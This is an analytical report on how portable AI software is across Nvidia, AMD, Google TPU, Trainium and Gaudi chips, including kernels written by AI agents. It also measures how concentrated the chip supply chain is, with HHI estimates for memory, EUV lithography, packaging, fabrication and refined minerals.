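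Google's TorchTPU registers the TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device through PrivateUse1, PyTorch's extension point for new hardware. In compiled mode, TorchDynamo still captures the graph, but TorchTPU translates it into StableHLO for XLA. This route uses neither TorchInductor nor Triton, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes. Developers with hand-written Triton kernels therefore have to replace them, for example with kernels written in Google's Pallas language.

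| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch (open) | PyTorch (open) | PyTorch with TorchTPU (open) |
| Compiler | Triton (open), then Nvidia's own tools (proprietary) | Triton and LLVM (open) | XLA (open), with a proprietary part for TPUs |
| Mathematics | cuBLAS, cuDNN (proprietary) | hipBLASLt, MIOpen (open) | mostly kernels that XLA generates |
| Communication | NCCL (open) | RCCL (open), adapted from NCCL | part of Google's TPU software (proprietary) |
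| Driver and runtime | mostly proprietary | mostly open | proprietary |

AWS has open-sourced much of Neuron, its software for Amazon's Trainium chips, including the driver, the kernel library and the compiler for hand-written kernels. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN.

In *Meganeura*, Malyshau (2026), an independent developer, describes a compiler that avoids vendors' AI software by reaching GPUs through Vulkan and Metal, two interfaces meant for graphics. Malyshau compared it with PyTorch on five workloads and five devices. With full 32-bit arithmetic, a training step typically took 1.8 times as long as in PyTorch, but on a separate AMD graphics card, three of the five training workloads ran faster. Malyshau attributes the remaining gaps to missing or poorly tuned kernels and found no limit in the interfaces themselves. Meganeura can't train across many machines, so it isn't an alternative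 for large models, but the results suggest that kernels matter more than access to CUDA.

### Moving graph learning to Intel's Gaudi

Less widely used code is usually harder to move to another maker's chips. Bu and Shin (2025), in *PyTorch-based Geometric Learning with Non-CUDA Processing Units*, adapted software for learning from graphs, such as social networks and molecules, to run on Intel's Gaudi 2 accelerator. Gaudi supports PyTorch, but graph learning also relies on add-on libraries that had kernels only for ordinary processors and CUDA.

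The first missing operation was scatter, which adds together values that share an index. For example, the values 5, 1 and 2 with indices 0, 1 and 0 produce 7 in position 0 and 1 in position 1. Graph networks use it to collect information from each node's neighbours. Bu and Shin rebuilt it from standard PyTorch functions that Gaudi already supported.

Once scatter worked, they could use it to replace the missing multiplication for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. Suppose row 0 of a sparse matrix has only two nonzero entries, a 2 in column 1 and a 3 in column 2. The other matrix has a single column, with 10 in row 1 and 5 in row 2. The replacement selects the 10 and the 5, multiplies them by 2 and 3 to get 20 and 15, and uses scatter to add both to row 0 of the result, for a total of 35.

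Bu and Shin found no such substitute for finding each point's nearest neighbours, so they ran that step on the ordinary processor and copied the results to Gaudi, which slows any program that needs it. They also had to deal with unexpected crashes and small numerical differences. They adapted 16 tutorials and 11 larger examples and published the code, so the next group can skip most of this work. Their port shows that graph learning can run on Gaudi, but they report no speeds, so it is unclear whether it is worth running there.

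### TPUs, Trainium and AMD in late 2026

In 2020, Google began offering PyTorch/XLA, a version of PyTorch for TPUs. It forced developers to mark which parts of their code to compile, often took very long to compile them, and had no proper eager mode. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists these faults and announces the replacement, TorchTPU, which Google built with Meta's PyTorch team and released as open source in October 2026. TorchTPU supports about 450 ATen operations, and its developers checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run on it.

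The 2023 test deliberately included rare functions, while popular models mostly use the same few common ones, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a developer with a standard model can now expect it to run.

Getting code to run well on a chip is harder than getting it to run at all. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchTPU* that many models split their attention calculation into pieces 64 numbers wide, while current TPUs work best with 128 or 256. Changing the width means changing the model.

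*From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU* (Lukyanenko, 2026) describes a similar problem with a small network that helps solve a twisting puzzle. One pass through the training data took 142.7 seconds on an Nvidia A100. The first working version on four TPU chips took 234.8 seconds, even after Lukyanenko had removed several GPU programming habits, such as selecting data without knowing the size of the result in advance. Switching on TorchTPU's automatic fusion cut this to 176.5 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to attention, whose pieces were only 32 numbers wide and left the TPU's 128-by-128 matrix unit almost empty. Rewriting attention cut the time to 132 seconds, slightly less than on the A100.

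This result shows how much speed can depend on software, because the time fell by 44% on the same hardware. It isn't evidence that a TPU is faster, since it compares four newer chips with a GPU from 2020. Lukyanenko also found that every new tensor size still triggered a fresh compilation, which Mince and colleagues had identified in 2023 as a cause of slowness.

For larger models, Google reports training runs with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 of its seventh-generation Ironwood TPUs. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, training used up to 52% of the chips' top speed, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's 52% is a best result, while Meta's figure of about 25% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama is an average over a whole project.

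Developers can also rewrite the training code and keep the recipe. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, using an open model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained with PyTorch on GPUs. They trained their version on TPUs with MaxText, a Google library built on JAX, and reached up to 57.4% of the chips' top speed. Their model matched the original on data not used in training. The institute had published all its data, code and training logs, which gave them an unusual advantage.

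Amazon's software is about as far along as Google's in design but less mature. AWS released TorchNeuron, which also uses PrivateUse1, as a public beta in October 2026 and is retiring its own version of PyTorch/XLA. The same release fixed a difference in how Trainium handles numbers too large for the 8-bit integer format, which holds values from −128 to 127. PyTorch normally wraps 300 around to 44, but Trainium's compiler used to produce 127. Such differences are hard to find because neither result crashes the program. The release also raised throughput for one large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, by as much as 2.5 times compared with the August release, so the earlier software had evidently been limiting much of Trainium's speed.

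AMD's software has improved most for new number formats. *Accelerating PyTorch on AMD GPUs with FlyDSL* (Simpson, 2026) describes new kernels for AMD's MI350 series that programmers can use through ordinary PyTorch operations. *PyTorch 正式接入 FlyDSL 后端，AMD MI350 系列 GPU 推理训练提速* (吴, 2026) reports that these kernels were on average 10% faster than the best earlier option on the same chips for 16-bit matrix multiplication, compared with 58% for one 8-bit format and 68% for one 4-bit format. Older formats have had years of tuning, so a rival chipmaker's disadvantage is probably greatest just after the industry adopts a new one.

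### Kernels written by AI

Writing kernels suits AI agents because a computer can check the result. An agent can compare a new kernel's output with that of a slower version known to be correct, time both, and try again.

Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model wrote almost all the kernels needed to bring a model to AMD's MI355X in about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Such work had previously taken up to 12 months. The three days covered only prompt processing for one model, so the two periods may not cover the same amount of work. Even if the real speedup were a tenth as large, a year's work would take about a month.

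Chipmakers now supply agents of their own. In April 2026, AWS released open-source tools that let coding assistants write Trainium kernels and measure their speed (AWS, 2026). AMD's Hyperloom looks for bottlenecks in a program, changes the code, and tests whether the result is faster and correct. *AMD ROCm 10* (辛, 2026) reports AMD's claim that systems with its new AI-assisted tools are on average 3.3 times as fast at inference and 2.4 times as fast at training as with its previous software. *AMD launches ROCm.ai to accelerate agentic AI development* (Chen, 2026) gives the 3.3 as a maximum, which would be much less impressive. Neither figure separates the agents' work from other improvements.

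Lukyanenko's port is a more independent example. Coding agents wrote the code and searched for bottlenecks, while Lukyanenko decided what to port and how to judge it. The code runs on a free online TPU service, and a port like this no longer needs a team of specialists.

However, tests that check only a model's output can miss errors that affect training. During Meganeura's development, a speech-recognition model's output agreed closely with PyTorch's, but its gradients were off by about 22%. Malyshau reduced the error to 0.023% by keeping the backward pass in full precision.

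### Does software lock-in protect Nvidia?

The largest buyers do not train only on Nvidia chips, so lock-in is not decisive. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, as Basile and colleagues note. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, describe how Meta trains on AMD GPUs as part of a fleet that also includes Nvidia's chips and Meta's own. They say the mix lowers costs and reduces dependence on one supplier. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Oracle as customers for TPUs, though a customer may use them only for inference.

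But these companies also show that moving away from Nvidia is expensive. The Meta paper has 58 authors, and the company's years of Nvidia-specific engineering made the move harder. Lock-in is largely a fixed cost, so it matters less the more chips a company buys. Suppose that moving a company's software costs $50 million and the rival's chips are 20% cheaper. At $34,000 per Nvidia chip, a company that needs 100,000 would save $680 million on chips, so it should move. A laboratory that needs eight would save about $54,000, which is less than many programmers' annual salary.

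The laboratory can still benefit from the big companies' work, because much of it ends up in PyTorch. If the laboratory's model is common, someone else has probably ported it already. Lock-in is strongest for small groups with unusual code, like the graph-learning software that Bu and Shin moved to Gaudi, and AI agents may help those groups most.

Inference is easier to move between chips than training because it needs no backward pass, and Nvidia already faces serious competition for it. In September, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported the first outside measurements of Google's Ironwood, which delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in 8-bit arithmetic. In a more realistic test in November, using the open model GLM-5.2, Shan and colleagues found that Ironwood produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar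 as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper with a 4-bit format, which loses some accuracy. All these comparisons depend on what customers pay as well as on speed.

After a poor result against Ironwood on another model, Nvidia also put engineers and large groups of AI agents to work on its own software, but its first new entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar over most of the test, according to Shan and colleagues. If agents make good kernels easy for everyone to produce, Nvidia's head start in software will matter less, and buyers will choose mainly by price, speed and availability.

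So software still makes it hard for customers to switch from Nvidia to other chips, but less so than in 2023, and hardly at all for its largest customers. More portable code helps those customers bargain with Nvidia, but it does much less to relieve a general shortage of AI chips, because TSMC manufactures the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

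## Which steps of the chip supply chain are concentrated, and how strongly?

TSMC is not the only supplier that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have in common. They also buy high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies, and TSMC prints their chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Other steps of the chain have more suppliers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) puts them on one scale by adding up the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent:

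HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

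SK Hynix had 57% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sales in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, the same as for a market with about 2.4 equal firms.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, collected such figures for the whole chain as of July 2026.

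| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 | market-tracker estimate |
| Design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 | market-tracker estimate |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 | market-tracker estimate |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | market-tracker estimate |
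| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | US government estimate |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 | only one firm makes them |

Market trackers, research firms that sell estimates of companies' sales, revise their numbers. Counterpoint first estimated the HBM shares for the third quarter of 2025 at 57, 22 and 21%, as Lapedus reported in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. Counterpoint now estimates them at 56, 23 and 21%.

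Buyers still have the same three memory suppliers, but the suppliers' shares have also changed since. By the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had fallen to 50% and Samsung had risen to 33%, with Micron at 18%, which lowers the index to about 3,900. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix.

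Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that a source names, so the 8,100 for packaging is TSMC's share squared (90²) and adds no information beyond that share. Omitting the unnamed suppliers causes little error, because even a single firm holding the other 10% would add only 100 points.

### Design software and chip design

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens are the three largest suppliers of chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). Engineers also use this software to find errors before anyone pays for production. A designer can switch suppliers, but its engineers must then learn new tools and redo much of their work. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, known as core intellectual property. American firms had 52% of that market around 2021 and the British firm Arm had 43%, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

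Lin expects control over chip design to be hard to maintain, because software and circuit blocks are much easier to copy and transfer than machines. China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all have firms that design logic chips.

Few of those firms sell many AI chips. Akimitsu quotes an analyst estimate that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, which implies an HHI of at least 7,396. If the estimate counts sales, it understates Google's share, because Google uses many of its TPUs itself. Buyers willing to adapt their software can use AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium instead.

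### Machines, wafers and chemicals

A foundry builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, etch the pattern into the film, and clean and flatten the surface.

Printing the finest chip patterns requires ASML's EUV lithography machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, of which ASML makes only about 15%, according to TrendForce (2025). The company has over 5,150 suppliers. A concentration index of 10,000 for the finished machine does not cover these suppliers, and some of their parts may also have only one source.

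The next best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Foundries can print fairly fine patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Lin notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC is widely reported to have made 7-nanometre chips this way. But ASML had 91% of the market for immersion machines, the best DUV type, and Japan's Nikon had 9%, for an HHI of 8,362. A buyer cut off from ASML's EUV machines would have to rely on DUV machines, also mostly from ASML.

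Each of the other types of machine has only a few suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared 2024 sales by country. American firms had 61% of the market for deposition tools, Japanese firms 15%, Dutch firms 11% and Chinese firms 7%. In dry etching, which carves the finest details, American firms had 59%, Japanese firms 29% and Chinese firms 11%.

A foundry can't etch a wafer with a deposition tool, so figures for the whole equipment market understate concentration at some steps. Akimitsu reports that five firms sell 70% of all chipmaking equipment. If they were equal in size, they would add only 980 points to the index, a level that suggests a competitive market. But around 2021, for example, two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, sold 96% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist for EUV and DUV lithography.

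Silicon wafers come from specialists that grow large, very pure crystals and slice them into discs. Five firms, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan, sell 90% of these wafers. If the five had equal shares, the HHI would be 1,620, below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration, but unequal shares could push it above that. A foundry can buy from any of the five once it has tested that firm's wafers in its own process.

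Japanese firms also make most of the photoresist. A foundry that changes its photoresist has to readjust the steps around it, so switching takes time even when a substitute is for sale. Japanese firms had 53% of the market for advanced photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, while American firms had 40% and Taiwanese firms had 7%.

### Leading-edge fabrication

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge factories, but moving a chip design to another foundry means redoing much of the layout, because each foundry has its own rules for the shapes and spacing of circuits.

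Akimitsu's 92% figure for this step is Taiwan's share and comes from a 2021 report. TSMC's share now differs from Taiwan's because the company's first factory in Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips, a recent though not the newest generation. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the whole foundry market, which includes older and simpler chips, at over 78%. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, but a lower share of the wider market is to be expected because more countries can make old chips than new ones.

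### High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

HBM is a special form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of ordinary computers. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Standard DRAM has more suppliers, including China's CXMT, which had 10% of the market in the second quarter of 2026. But it can't replace the HBM on an AI chip because it delivers data far too slowly to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. AI servers do use a good deal of standard DRAM next to their main processors.

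The leading AI chips need TSMC's CoWoS packaging because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between memory and logic, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. Intel and several specialist packaging firms offer comparable methods, but nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS, as CNAS notes. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of "advanced (CoWoS) packaging" at 90%, but the share is high partly because this definition of the market uses TSMC's own name for its process.

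Packaging also has its own suppliers. The interposer sits on a substrate, a dense circuit board whose layers are insulated with a material called ABF. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) describes ABF substrates as an additional bottleneck, although their prices in Taiwan were still well below their 2022 peak.

### Refined minerals

For minerals, Akimitsu measures the shares of countries instead of firms. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably at current prices.

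| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

The concentration index rises at each stage, from reserves to mining to refining. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's graphite reserves and about a quarter of its rare earth reserves, but produces very little of either. For most of these minerals, concentration therefore depends more on where companies built refineries than on where the ore is. Cobalt is a partial exception, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the reserves and mines 73% of the world's output.

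These four minerals mostly go into wiring, batteries and magnets, so they matter more for powering data centres than for making chips. Akimitsu links three raw materials to the chips themselves: silicon metal, of which China makes 87%, tungsten (79%) and gallium (99%). Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains traces of gallium, which refiners recover while turning the ore into alumina.

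Some materials are easier to replace than others. Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no cobalt and had more than 55% of the electric-car battery market in 2025. Ferrite magnets avoid rare earths but have about a tenth of the magnetic strength. Manufacturers can make synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, but China accounts for 91 to 94% of the battery-grade supply, so switching to it would not reduce dependence on China. Gallium has no good substitute, but other countries could produce it. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. A study that Akimitsu cites estimated that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production.

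### Why a cheap input can matter more than its price

A concentrated supplier can do harm by raising its price or by not delivering. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to separate the two. If C is the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit, the input's share of the cost is θ = px ÷ C. For small price changes,

∂ln C ÷ ∂ln p = θ

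A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. If memory makes up half the cost of a device, a 1% rise in the price of memory makes the device 0.5% more expensive. The producer may respond by using slightly less memory, but this hardly alters the result when the price change is small.

Akimitsu calls gallium's share of a chip's cost negligible but gives no number. World production can be used to estimate an upper limit. The world produced about 909,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025, which would cost $909 million at an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram. Epoch AI estimates that the components of Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips cost $52 billion that year. Even if all that gallium had gone into those chips, it would have made up 1.7% of their component cost, and doubling its price would have added another 1.7%. The true share is far smaller, because most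 gallium is used elsewhere.

If gallium runs out, products that need it can't be made at any price. Carmakers faced this problem with chips in 2021. CNAS describes cars worth tens of thousands of dollars left unfinished for lack of chips that cost a few dollars, at an estimated cost to the industry of $210 billion.

The logic die of an AI chip is made of silicon. Gallium compounds are more important in power converters, radio equipment and the lasers of optical links, so a gallium shortage would probably affect the equipment around the AI chip before the chip itself. That could still delay a data centre, but manufacturers might redesign power converters to use silicon parts, at some loss of efficiency.

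HBM, by contrast, made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a 30% rise in its price would raise that cost by roughly 20%. Buyers are therefore vulnerable to price increases by its three makers as well as to shortages.

Prices can also build up along the chain when several expensive steps each have a dominant supplier. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a series of monopolies charges more and sells less than a single monopoly that owns all the steps. Suppose buyers will buy 100 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 20 to make. A single monopolist that owns both steps earns the most by charging 60 and selling 40 units. If one monopolist makes the part and another sells the finished product, the first charges 60 for the part, the second adds a margin and charges 80, and buyers get only 20 units. Chip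 companies can limit this markup with long-term contracts that fix quantities as well as prices.

### Does concentration rise upstream?

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steadily upstream, from about 1,150 for the use of AI models and 1,410 for cloud computing to nearly 10,000 for gallium and EUV machines. Measurement errors can't explain so large a gap between the extremes, but the evidence that the rise is steady is much less convincing.

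Concentration peaks in the middle of the supply chain, at chip design, fabrication, packaging and EUV lithography, and again at the refineries, rather than rising steadily upstream. Nvidia's share of AI chips implies an index of at least 7,396 just one step upstream of the cloud, well above the figures for memory and design software further up. Refining is more concentrated than mining in every case Akimitsu measured. Copper mining, at the start of the chain, has an index of 1,206, lower than that of cloud computing.

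The downstream figure is also weak. Akimitsu takes its data on model use from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many providers. Its users want variety, and people who use a company's chatbot directly don't appear in its data. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, a share that is unlikely to hold worldwide.

A larger problem is that the index counts firms at most steps but countries for minerals. Using the shares already given, and treating companies as belonging to the country of their head office, one can work out both versions for several steps:

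| Step | HHI by firm | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models (2025) | about 490 | at least 4,039 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | at least 3,969 |
| Design software | 2,030 | at least 9,216 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 6,682 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | at least 8,100 | at least 8,464 |
| EUV machines | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |

The country figure for models comes from Akimitsu's count of 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations made 79 and American ones 68. The figure for design software comes from Lin's estimate that American firms had 96% of the market around 2021.

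By country, every step in the table is highly concentrated, with a lowest score of about 4,000. Much of the contrast between a competitive downstream end and a monopolised upstream end therefore comes from switching between counting firms and counting countries. A cloud company negotiating over price should use the firm figures, because Synopsys and Cadence compete for its business even though both are American. But one export rule can bind both firms, so a government worried about an embargo should use the country figures. A single licensing system can likewise make China's gallium refiners act as one supplier.

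Sources can assign the same firm to different countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that maps the chip supply chain, classifies companies by headquarters, regardless of where their factories are. Mattson Technology makes chip equipment in the United States, but the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town has owned it since 2016. Lin lists it among the American firms that dominate rapid heating tools, while CSET counts it towards China's 35% share of the market for dry stripping tools.

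### Where a market ends, and what concentration means

The index also depends on which products count as one market. In the second quarter of 2026, it was about 3,900 for HBM but about 2,750 for DRAM as a whole. It is 10,000 for EUV machines, while CSET's 2024 country shares for all lithography equipment (79% for the Netherlands and 17% for Japan) give about 6,500. TrendForce puts ASML alone at 94% of the lithography market in the same year. The two sources probably include different machines, and the gap between them shows how rough such shares are.

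Whether concentration in the United States appears to have risen or fallen depends on how markets are defined. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, who found that concentration rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 while it fell in local markets. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang found that the median concentration index in narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019. Akimitsu argues that each step of the AI chain is a market because its buyers have no ready substitute. That is a good reason to treat HBM separately from DRAM, and EUV separately from older lithography. The argument works less well for cloud computing, where a customer who needs thousands of connected AI chips has fewer options than one who wants to host a website.

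Concentration figures can mislead even when the market is well defined, because concentration isn't the same as market power, the ability to keep prices above cost. Carl Shapiro, an economist whom Akimitsu cites, points out that a firm may have a large market share simply because it is better than its rivals. Steven Berry and colleagues reject the old practice of inferring market power directly from concentration figures and call for studies of each industry.

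The HHI is a poor guide to what buyers pay in a given year. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the HBM market became less concentrated, with its HHI falling from about 4,760 to 3,900, yet memory became scarcer and more expensive. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and Counterpoint's figures put total DRAM sales in mid-2026 at almost five times their level a year earlier. Advanced packaging had about twice the HHI of HBM, but its shortage eased over 2025 as TSMC added capacity. TSMC has also kept some production for long-standing customers such as Apple, at lower prices than AI companies would pay. The HHI is more useful for showing how few alternatives buyers would have if a supplier failed or refused to sell.

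### A map of who supplies whom

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) recorded links between organisations instead of market shares. They began with 36 AI model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For every month since November 2022, they searched Google for news of each developer's partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract from each page, in two passes, who supplied, funded or worked with whom. After removing rarely mentioned names, they had a network of 4,520 organisations. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. One had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer accessible.

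Cen and colleagues also calculated an HHI based on each company's share of relationships. On the usual 10,000-point scale, it is 540 for computing and hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. This order agrees with Akimitsu's broad claim that hardware is more concentrated than models. These low figures are consistent with the much higher ones for packaging and memory because Cen and colleagues give every relationship the same weight. In a given month, TSMC's production of nearly all of Nvidia's leading chips counts for no more than a start-up's small order. They expect weighting by revenue to raise the figures.

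A second calculation ranks organisations by how far upstream they are. TSMC comes first, but Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing power, rank above the chip designer Broadcom. A customer of any of these three can rent from another provider, so being far upstream doesn't make a supplier hard to replace.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has been rising, and their measures of inequality between companies support this. However, they also report that the number of equal-sized companies implied by the HHI has tended to rise, which means the HHI has tended to fall. The network has grown so much that its largest companies can become larger relative to the typical company while each holds a smaller share of the total.

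The map is least complete where Akimitsu finds the highest concentration. It relies on public, mostly English-language pages, and its searches start from model developers, so it covers developers' deals far better than those of wafer makers or gallium refiners. For example, the links that Cen and colleagues describe for ASML are its €1.3 billion investment in Mistral AI and the two companies' joint work on AI models. ASML's lithography machines matter far more to the chip supply, but their routine delivery seldom makes the news.

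## Why do so few firms make these parts, and how fast could others enter?

Very few new firms outside China have tried to enter the narrow steps of the chip supply chain, even though the firms there are very profitable and high profits usually attract competitors. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts the margins of the three big memory makers at 75% or more.

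### The cost of a factory

A single leading-edge factory, or fab, costs more than $20 billion, according to Brown, a trade journalist citing Bloomberg. If the owner spreads $20 billion over five years and the fab can process 20,000 wafers a month, the construction cost is about $16,700 per wafer at full capacity and $33,300 at half capacity, before materials, staff or electricity.

A newcomer's fab is likely to run well below capacity at first, because customers want proof that it can make their chips before they commit. They have to study the process, make test chips and plan capacity with the foundry, which takes about five years in all, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei.

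TSMC can pay for new fabs out of its profits. Its operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was about $24 billion, more than the price of a fab, on revenue of $40.2 billion (a margin of 60.3%). It also converts machines from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, which a firm without older fabs can't do.

But cost can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could each afford a fab but don't know how to run one. CNAS reports that the five companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026.

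### Why defects cost a newcomer so much

A speck of dust or a flaw in a film can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none is the yield, the share of dies that work:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The table applies this to two die sizes, assuming a wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 65 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones.

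| Die area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | $680 |
| 8 cm² | 0.3 | 9% | $3,390 |
| 4 cm² | 0.1 | 67% | $210 |
| 4 cm² | 0.3 | 30% | $460 |

A newcomer with three times as many defects has to process five times as many wafers for each good 8 cm² die, so each one costs five times as much. The 4 cm² die costs 2.2 times as much, and a 1 cm² phone chip about 1.2 times. The largest AI dies are around 8 cm², so they are among the worst products for an inexperienced foundry to start with.

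Spare circuits reduce the yield lost to defects. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 identical computing blocks, but the standard version needs only 132 of them, so Nvidia can switch off blocks with defects and still sell the chip. If blocks like these made up three-quarters of an 8 cm² die, only the other 2 cm² would have to be free of defects, and the yield would be 82% at the lower defect rate and 55% at the higher one. The newcomer's cost disadvantage would shrink from a factor of five to about 1.5. Memory makers add spare rows and columns of cells for the same reason. Real defects also tend to cluster, so more dies are free of them than the formula predicts.

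### Learning through volume

Engineers reduce defects by running wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting the process. In 1994, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured how much this experience lowers costs, using data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20% each time a firm's cumulative output doubled. A firm that has made 16 times as many chips as a newcomer has doubled its output four more times, so at that rate its cost per chip is about 41% (0.8⁴) of the newcomer's.

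Two other findings are more encouraging for newcomers. Firms learned from their competitors' production, though only a third as much per chip as from their own, and they learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. In most cases, experience with one generation of DRAM helped little with the next, so a newcomer has its best chance when a new generation starts.

Each new process generation is hard even for TSMC, which expected the start of 2-nanometre production to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach high volume, so it starts early. Its next major process, A14, is due in volume production in 2028, and by July 2026 the yield on an A14 memory test circuit was already close to 90%.

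The 20% figure may be too high for modern logic chips. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász and colleagues estimated that learning through production is weaker than commonly believed and that much of it crosses borders. One likely reason is that chip designers pass on what they learn when they work with several foundries. If these preliminary estimates hold up, TSMC's volume protects it less than the older study suggests, while its early start on each process and its customers' trust protect it more.

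### How ASML came to be the only maker of EUV machines

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the best DUV machines, so it can print much finer patterns in one exposure. But it is hard to produce and steer. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, striking each one twice to turn it into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections.

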